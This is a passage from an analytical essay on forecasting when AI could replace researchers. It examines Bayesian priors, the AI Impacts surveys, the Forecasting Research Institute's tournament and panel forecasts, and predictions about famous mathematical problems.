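Several pieces of moderate evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose scores are rising quickly on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), and each rise alone favours "yes" by 6 to 1. Multiplying the three ratios gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 to 1, which would raise a probability of 0.54% to 54%.

The multiplication is valid only if a rise on one benchmark would not make rises on the others more likely in a world where the milestone is far off. In practice, larger models and longer training raise all three scores. In the extreme case where the scores always rise together, the second and third rises add no evidence after the first, so the total stays at 6 to 1 and the probability is 3%.

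A less extreme hypothetical case gives a similar result. If "yes" is true, all three scores are certain to rise. If "no" is true, the first has a 1/6 chance of rising, the second has an 80% chance of rising if the first does, and the third has a 90% chance if both do. The evidence then favours "yes" by 6 × 1/0.8 × 1/0.9, or about 8 to 1, and the probability of "yes" is 4%. A forecaster who treated the trends as independent would have overstated the strength of her evidence by a factor of about 26.

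Benchmarks can also share faults. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that researchers have found signs of test material in the training data for many of them. If developers train models for tests of this kind, scores on all of them will rise even if the models get no better at research.

The same problem affects agreement between forecasters. Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it, though they add that all these methods have serious limitations. The methods differ, but the people who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets see the same new AI models and read many of the same forecasts. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one opinion, but much weaker evidence than three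 independent ones. A different kind of observation would be better evidence, such as a laboratory that stopped hiring researchers for a year and kept up its rate of discovery.

### Disputes over the prior

The reference class is the weakest part of the argument. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested other classes, including hard business problems, ancient ambitions such as immortality and making gold cheaply from lead, and the time between the first idea of a technology and a working version. Computers took about a century from Charles Babbage's designs to the first working machines. If that were typical, f would be about 1/100, though it would be far smaller if alchemy were the reference class.

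The record of failures helps forecasters choose between such classes. If a forecaster starts with equal weights on f = 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the failures up to 2020 change the weights to about 7%, 36% and 56%, because an early success would have been very likely if f were 1/10. Even with the optimistic f of 1/50, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 60 to 1 to reach an even chance of success by the end of 2028. Forecasters who disagree about the class should therefore still agree that a confident forecast of success in the next two years needs strong evidence.

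The start date makes little difference by itself. Davidson considered 2000 as an alternative, because by then a billion dollars would buy roughly the computing power of a human brain. With f = 1/300, this raises the figure for 2027 and 2028 only from 0.54% to 0.61%. He also considered starting in 5000 BC, because people have wanted to automate work since ancient times. Technology advanced so slowly before 1956 that he counted the whole period as between 139 and 220 modern years. Including them lowers the figure to between 0.34% and 0.39%.

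A late start and a high f together change the result a great deal. Someone might argue that serious attempts to replace researchers began only at the end of 2023, which gives three failures, and that f should be 1/10. The chance of success in the next two years is then 2/14, or 14%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1 is enough to raise it to 50%. This position is coherent, but it requires a reference class in which half of the projects succeed within nine years. It also risks counting the same evidence twice. If the forecaster chose 2023 because language models had become so capable, that capability is already part of the prior, and the forecaster can't use it again to update.

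A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that introduced the work, argued for an earlier date on different grounds. The reader reasoned that the number of people interested in the timing of AI keeps growing, so most of them will live near the end of the wait. If the growth is exponential, a typical one lives about one doubling before AI arrives. But people could have reasoned the same way in the 1960s, and the field has doubled many times since. The argument works only if the growth continues until AI arrives and then stops, which nobody can know in advance.

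Failures in 1970 are also weak evidence about the systems of 2026. A contributor to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects that the rule treats every trial alike, whereas technology improves and presumably makes success more likely over time. The objection is correct, and it is a serious problem for Laplace's rule, which would give a 67% chance of success within two years without the seventy failures. But with f = 1/300, ignoring every failure since 1956 raises the two-year chance only from 0.54% to 0.66%.

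Davidson also tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes success almost impossible in the early years and more likely later. With the chance of success in the first hundred years still set at 25%, his calendar-year figure for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The rise is small because these models include no information about how many achievements remain. A forecaster who has good reason to think that only one remains should give a much higher probability, but that reason is evidence about current systems, and the forecaster needs to defend its strength.

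The most important disagreement is over whether a trend should replace the prior altogether. Davidson accepts that it sometimes should. If people can measure their progress and its speed, they can extrapolate the trend, as they did for decades with the number of transistors on a chip. Laplace made the same point about the sunrise.

For AI research there are such trends, including the growth of time horizons, but nobody knows what level would let a company do without its researchers. That uncertainty affects the forecast date less than one might expect if growth is exponential. Suppose the required time horizon is between one month and ten years, and time horizons double every six months. Ten years is 120 times as long as one month, or about seven doublings, so the possible dates span about three and a half years. It is harder to know whether any level on that measure would be enough, since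 a system could finish very long software tasks and still choose poor research questions.

A forecaster can put a number on this doubt. Suppose the chance that AI can replace a research staff by the end of 2028 is 60% if a trend measures the right thing, and the prior of 0.54% if it doesn't. Her forecast is then 30% if she is 50% confident that the trend measures the right thing, and 6.5% if she is 10% confident. Moving from 0.54% to 30% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 80 to 1, so she still has to justify her 50% confidence. The trend's steepness is not enough, because a trend that measured the wrong thing could be just as steep.

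## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 when machines would outperform people. Unlike Davidson's imaginary forecaster, who knew nothing about current AI systems, these researchers know them well. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all of the questions had stayed the same since 2016, so we can follow how opinion changed.

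### How AI Impacts collects and combines the answers

According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its surveys were answered by 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2022 survey covered two machine-learning conferences and the 2023 survey covered five conferences and a journal.

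Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in an earlier version of the same paper that they wrote to 20,066 researchers in 2023, and that about 18,500 of the addresses worked. They offered everyone $50 because a trial had shown that people answered more often when offered that amount. The response rate was 15%. Each person saw only some of the questions, chosen at random, so about 250 people estimated when AI would be able to do each narrow task.

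For each milestone, a respondent gives three points on a curve, for example a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 66. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, which is often used for waiting times. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. The three answers in the example match the simplest gamma curve, in which a milestone not yet reached has the same 3.4% chance of arriving each year. Most people's answers don't match any gamma curve exactly, so the analysts use the closest one. If someone writes "never", the analysts enter 100 million years.

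Finally, the analysts average the respondents' curves year by year to get the combined forecast. Averaging can make an early date in that forecast misleading. If one respondent in ten is certain that a milestone will arrive by 2027 and the other nine give it no chance, the average for 2027 is 10%, even though none of them gave that probability.

### The date for every task

The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". Respondents consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Physical tasks count too, so this is a harder target than Davidson's AGI. Machines that met this definition could replace a research staff or a whole company's workforce.

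| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median forecast for when AI will be able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The wider choice of venues in 2023 doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest.

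The median date for every occupation moved much further, by 48 years, but the change was similar in proportion to the expected wait. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' expected wait fell from 37 years to 24 for the first milestone and from 142 to 93 for the second, a drop of about 35% in each case.

AI Impacts published the 2024 survey in September 2026 and summed up its results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecast dates generally kept getting earlier. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that researchers in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, four years later than in the 2023 survey.

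For a debate about the next year or two, the 10% dates matter more than the medians. At the end of 2023, Davidson's formula with f = 1/300 gave about a 1.1% chance of AGI within four years. The 2023 respondents gave a harder milestone a 10% chance by 2027. Moving from 1.1% to 10% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 to 1. The respondents may have had such evidence from their own work, but the 10% could also come from a confident minority.

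### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts calls an occupation fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply should be no later than the date for every task. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, and the gap was even wider in the two earlier surveys.

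Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. One is that only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Linear interpolation between the two published points for occupations gives about a 15% chance of full automation by 2047, compared with a 50% chance for all tasks. Disruption alone would explain the difference only if respondents thought it was about 70% likely by then.

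Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or estimated when companies would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

The order of the questions is perhaps the most convincing explanation. Respondents first estimate when four particular occupations will be automated, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last and date that too, and only then date the automation of all occupations. Someone who has just predicted 2070 for surgeons and 2120 for judges can hardly predict 2047 for all occupations. No similar questions come before the one about every task, so people may answer it from a general impression of progress. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents to name and date the hardest task first.

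A third method gave a result close to the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had happened since they began working in it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. But the calculation does not account for acceleration, and it covers areas of AI research rather than all human work.

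Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgement. He combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations and found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range summarises what researchers believed better than 2047 or 2116 alone.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

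AI Impacts words every question about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take for the event to become that likely to have happened. The other half receive three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability that the event will happen within each. People with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

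In the 2023 survey, respondents who estimated years gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2040, 17 years away, while those who estimated probabilities put that date 34 years away, in 2057. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts doesn't know which wording is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

One likely cause is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% implies that it will get that high. A respondent who doubts that machines will ever do every task has to write "never" or an enormous number, and may instead choose a date that looks reasonable. When asked for the chance within given periods, the same person can easily write "40%" beside the longest one.

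This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date after the release of ChatGPT. The shift was still real, because AI Impacts used both wordings in each survey. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 37 years of 2022.

### Automating the AI researcher

One of the four occupations in the survey is "AI researcher". Machines that did this job better and more cheaply than people would meet the strong form of the innovator milestone, at least within AI research. Respondents expected this to happen later than the automation of truck drivers and shop assistants, but it was the only one of the four occupations with an earlier forecast date in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey.

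Respondents also expected work like their own to be among the last automated. When they named an occupation that would be automated late, 91 chose one in computing or mathematics and 77 chose one in the sciences. Management, which matters for the organisation milestone, had 49 mentions. Some of this may be bias, because people know the difficult parts of their own jobs better than those of other people's. Respondents also skipped the question about AI researchers more often than any other. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 10% of those who saw it left it blank, against an average of 4%.

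Two of the narrower tasks are parts of an AI researcher's job. In 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference in 2035, and to carry out a new study and write a paper good enough for such a conference in 2042. By contrast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

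AI Impacts also asked about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

That answer fits poorly with another, from 2023, in which respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of each input. They thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort would have had one of the smallest effects. If they are right, making researchers much more productive would speed up AI progress only modestly. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered 0% or 100%.

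### Narrower tasks and when AI could do them

The forecasts for the narrower tasks are the only part of the survey that anyone can begin to score. AI Impacts calls a task feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". It doesn't appoint anyone to judge when a task has met this definition, so the last column below is an estimate based on other evidence.

| Task, without further human help | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
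|---|---|---|
| Download an open language model and fine-tune it to score better on a benchmark | by 2028 | Reached by the end of 2025 |
| Build a website that takes payments | by 2028 | Reached by the end of 2025 |
| Create a song indistinguishable from a famous musician's new one | by 2028 | Disputable |
| Replicate a machine-learning study | 2035 | Probably reached in 2026 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not reached |
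| Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | 2042 | Possibly reached in 2026 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Largely reached in 2026 |

The first two dates are based on Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. An expert needs less time than that to fine-tune a small model with standard tools, or to build a simple payment site that uses an existing payment service. For the two machine-learning studies, the main evidence is OpenAI's automated research intern of September 2026. The intern does well-defined tasks, and a replication fits that description better than a new study does. The 722 mathematics papers by an OpenAI model are strong evidence about AI's ability to prove theorems, but weaker evidence about its ability to choose which theorems to prove.

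Every task that AI has mastered was early by this measure. That proves little by itself, because all the median dates lie after 2026, so no task could be late yet. A fairer test compares how many of the seven tasks AI has mastered with how many respondents expected it to have mastered by now. If each task had a constant yearly chance of being mastered that matched its median, a task with a median of five years would have a 34% chance of being mastered within three years, and one with a median of 19 years would have a 10% chance. The chances for all seven add up to an expected total of about one and a half tasks. AI has mastered two, and probably two or three more.

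The selected tasks include most of those that respondents expected to take longest, so they aren't a random sample. Their outcomes also aren't independent, because better general-purpose models helped with nearly all of the tasks. The result is therefore moderate evidence that the 2023 respondents underestimated the pace of progress.

### Possible reasons for the errors

Critics of the surveys often point to the low response rate and suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of very capable AI. In any case, people who worry about AI probably expect very capable AI sooner than others, so removing them would make the forecast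 dates later and the errors larger.

AI Impacts found one bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others. Even if they made up half of all researchers, correcting for this would move the average date by only about a year. AI Impacts finds people through their papers, so it misses company researchers who no longer publish, which may be a bigger gap in the sample. They would have seen unreleased models, but nobody knows how they would have answered.

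Lack of practice better explains the inconsistent answers. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and they treat the effects of wording as a sign of inaccuracy. But lack of practice doesn't explain why the errors mostly go in one direction, since random errors should largely cancel out among hundreds of people. Todd also found that superforecasters, who are practised at forecasting, underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did.

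Vague wording affects the task dates. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about since 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. This may be partly because respondents estimate how many years remain and the fitted curve starts on the day of the survey, so the combined date can't be in the past. For example, the 2023 survey asked when AI would write simple Python programs from a specification, which GPT-4 could already do. If people disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone like this, its date moves later with each new survey.

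Forecasters did fairly well on precise questions over a short period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts of end-of-2025 benchmark scores with the actual scores. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

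These forecasters looked only about a year ahead, so their success may be due as much to the short period as to the precise questions. The survey's forecast for a famous open problem was almost three decades too late, even though the question was precisely worded and mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof.

A simpler explanation for the direction of the errors is that AI progress sped up and most people had not expected it to. Todd, whose forecasts were also too slow, writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The researchers who answered in October 2023 had not yet seen the faster trend. House wiring is the one task in the table that AI clearly cannot yet do, and it depends on robots as well as language models.

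## Two panels of experts and superforecasters

Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey got no reward for accuracy, and most of the questions had no exact rule for judging the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run two panels that fix both problems. Each includes superforecasters as well as experts, so the panels also test whether skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to AI.

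### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the experts had studied dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, while the superforecasters had a record of accuracy, but only over short periods. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

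By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a report on the accuracy of those forecasts that September. The report's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved on four tests. The tests are MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

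| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95 (lower is better). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

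The table makes the experts look much better than the evidence warrants. On each row, the experts' probability is between 2 and 4 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes that the four results were independent. They weren't, because better language models contributed to all of them. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by no more than about 4 to 1. It is also not very surprising when an event that someone gave a 25% chance happens.

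The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more from the technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the results don't support a general rule that either group understands new technology better.

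Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change method but not trend extrapolation.

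The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the long-term risks, so these results offer little help in deciding whom to believe about the distant future. A question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists may be more revealing. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

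### How the monthly panel sets and scores its questions

The institute's second panel began in June 2025 and sends out five or six questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The 339 experts were 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and superforecasters spent a median of 90.

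The sample improves on that of AI Impacts by deliberately including company staff. Even so, employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and their main results hardly changed. The four professions also gave similar forecasts. The low response from laboratory staff may therefore matter less than one would expect, unless those who declined knew more than those who took part.

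Each question comes with background figures and resolution criteria. For example, the question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, asks for the best score by a given date on the first three of its four difficulty tiers. Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, supplies the score. If Epoch AI stops publishing results, at least three outside specialists help the institute settle the question. The institute can also adjust a score if a model has trained on the problems.

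The institute scores yes-or-no questions with the Brier score. For a quantity such as a benchmark result, a panellist gives three numbers, her 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. She thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the first number, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 75% chance of falling below the third. The penalty for each number depends on its percentile, written as a fraction p:

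penalty = p × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher

penalty = (1 − p) × (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is lower

The median expert's three numbers for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%, and the outcome was 40.7%. A panellist who gave these numbers would receive penalties of 0.25 × 17.4 = 4.35, 0.5 × 9.7 = 4.85 and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, for a total of 9.35. A panellist who answered 38%, 41% and 44% would receive a total of 1.65.

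This rule rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a panellist raises her 75th percentile by one point above what she believes. She expects a 75% chance that the outcome will be lower, which would add 0.25 to her penalty, and a 25% chance that it will be higher, which would reduce her penalty by 0.75. The expected increase and reduction are equal, so she gains nothing by moving away from her true belief.

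### Forecasts compared with outcomes

In October 2026 Todd, a member of the panel, compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened by then. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

| Quantity | Panel's median forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
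|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 23% | at least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised AI company revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

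The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath, a maths benchmark, were too low, and the error grew with time. The best score when the experts answered was 19%. The result at the end of 2025 was about ten points above their median forecast, but just inside the median expert's middle range of 23.3% to 41.3%. Nine months later the best score was 94%, well above the median forecasts for the end of 2027, which were 55% from the experts and 38% from the public. It also exceeded the median expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030, which was 93%. The experts also gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous maths problems that each carry a $1 million reward.

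Some panellists explained their low forecasts by writing that the fastest progress was over, or that too few good proofs existed to train on. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Panellists with high forecasts often used a reference class. One noted that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and that scores on a science benchmark had risen similarly. This panellist thought a FrontierMath score of 70% to 80% or more was plausible by 2028, which was much more accurate than the median forecast but still underestimated the pace of progress.

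Respondents to Epoch AI's separate survey forecast 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. They may have had a better starting point, because they knew of a 24% score for OpenAI's o3 model, while the panel saw only the 19% from Epoch AI's own tests.

FrontierMath is an imperfect test because OpenAI paid for its development and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to some of the problems. But AI has since proved hundreds of new theorems, so leaked problems are unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores.

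In late 2025, the experts expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out beneath the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while each of the previous leaders had solved one. With so few problems, a 33% score is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems. The forecast was too low by either figure, but the size of the error is hard to judge.

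The expert panel's short-term and long-term forecasts of time horizons imply different rates of progress. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which would mean a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or they answered the two questions without comparing them. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

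Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of income scaled up to a full year. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and the two companies passed that figure about six months early. Todd predicted $225 billion for frontier AI companies, which is the only one of his forecasts that he thinks may be too high.

As with the AI Impacts tasks, the deadlines in the table have not passed, so only forecasts that were too low can have been proved wrong so far. Todd's list is also short, with five of his own forecasts. Three were within the range he gave and two predicted much slower progress than occurred, and the same few AI models affected most of the five.

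The forecasts for the end of 2025, including the one on FrontierMath, avoid this bias because their deadline has passed. In another of these forecasts, most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of American work, and Todd gives the outcome as 5.7%. But this apparent underestimate may come from a mistake in the background figures. The institute had told panellists that AI assisted with 2% of work hours in late 2024, based on an early version of a study whose later version implies about 4.1%. The panellists therefore overestimated the growth, expecting the share to double when it rose by about 40%.

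### Averaging a slow trend and a fast one

Todd blames his own errors mainly on choosing numbers between the old, slow trend in AI capabilities and the faster one that began in 2024.

For example, suppose a measure of AI ability doubled every eight months under the old trend and every four months under the new one. Over the next two years, it would double three times under the old trend, growing by a factor of 8, and six times under the new one, growing by a factor of 64. A forecaster who takes the midpoint, four and a half doublings, predicts growth by a factor of about 23. If the fast trend continues, the measure will reach nearly three times the level she forecast.

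Splitting the difference is not a mistake if she thinks the two trends are equally likely, because every median from 8 to 64 then has the same expected penalty under the panel's scoring rule. But if she becomes 60% confident in the fast trend, her median should be 64, because she now thinks that result is more likely than not. A small change in her confidence can therefore change the best single answer by a factor of up to eight. Her three percentiles would be more informative than her median alone. At even odds they should include both 8 and 64, which would show that she expects one or the other rather than something in between.

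Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. One way to correct for this is to track the odds of solving a problem instead of the score. Between April and December 2025, the best FrontierMath score rose from 19% to 40.7%, which almost tripled the odds, from 0.23 to 0.69. If the odds had grown by the same factor over the next eight and a half months, the score would have reached 67%. It actually reached 94%, so even a forecaster who avoided both mistakes would have needed to expect a further acceleration. Todd admits that he gave too little weight to that possibility as well.

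### Output and employment

Todd and most of the panel correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. Revenue of $100 billion a year, though large for two companies, is only about a third of 1% of annual American output.

This success took little insight, since anyone who assumed no change would have shared it. But it does limit how far one should correct the panel, because moving every forecast about AI earlier would have improved those about benchmarks and worsened those about jobs. One panellist gave a plausible reason for the difference. When part of an economy speeds up, the slow parts hold back the whole economy more than before, just as a blockage in the Suez Canal would be more costly if much more shipping passed through it.

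The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of experts expected a fall of more than 4%. The survey did not ask how much of this slowdown the experts attributed to AI.

AI can replace a research staff or a whole workforce only if it is highly capable and organisations hand the work over to it. The panel's record on benchmarks is a reason to expect that capability earlier than its experts do, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon companies will act on it.

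### Dates for general AI

The panel survey published in June 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a highly skilled (90th-percentile) professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much as human labour. Davidson's definition allowed no extra cost, so a system could meet the survey's definition and still be too expensive to replace human workers.

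The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. After accounting for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, an expert with exactly these views would give it a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

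AI Impacts' respondents had given an earlier date, 2047, for machines that could do every task, including physical ones. Wording may explain part of the difference, since the panel's question mentions every occupation, and AI Impacts also got later dates when it asked about occupations.

The institute's post on updated timelines gives no earlier AGI date for comparison. The answers that changed were ratings of AI's effect on society by 2040, which the panel first gave in the summer of 2025. The ratings use a scale from the writer Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. Most individuals' ratings changed little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

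The panel's first survey, which asked about general progress, shows how much a question's wording can matter. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match. After criticism from a blogger who writes as titotal, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

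The two statements can be very different. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, because the institute scores such answers by their squared error, which makes the expected share the best answer. Yet the first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", and the second sees a 23% chance. Some panellists probably also misread the question, as at least one superforecaster said he had. The published figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

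For the AGI question of 2026, panellists avoid this problem by giving the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They are still forecasting the panel's opinion rather than AI itself, so an expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2045.

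## Forecasts that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem

Forecasts about famous mathematical problems are the clearest test of how well people predict the innovator milestone. Each problem has an exact statement, and a proof either settles it or doesn't, whereas people can argue about whether AGI has arrived. The best-known list is the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003. The other six were still open in 2025.

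### Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected 277 experts' forecasts of the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six problems. The median forecasts were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

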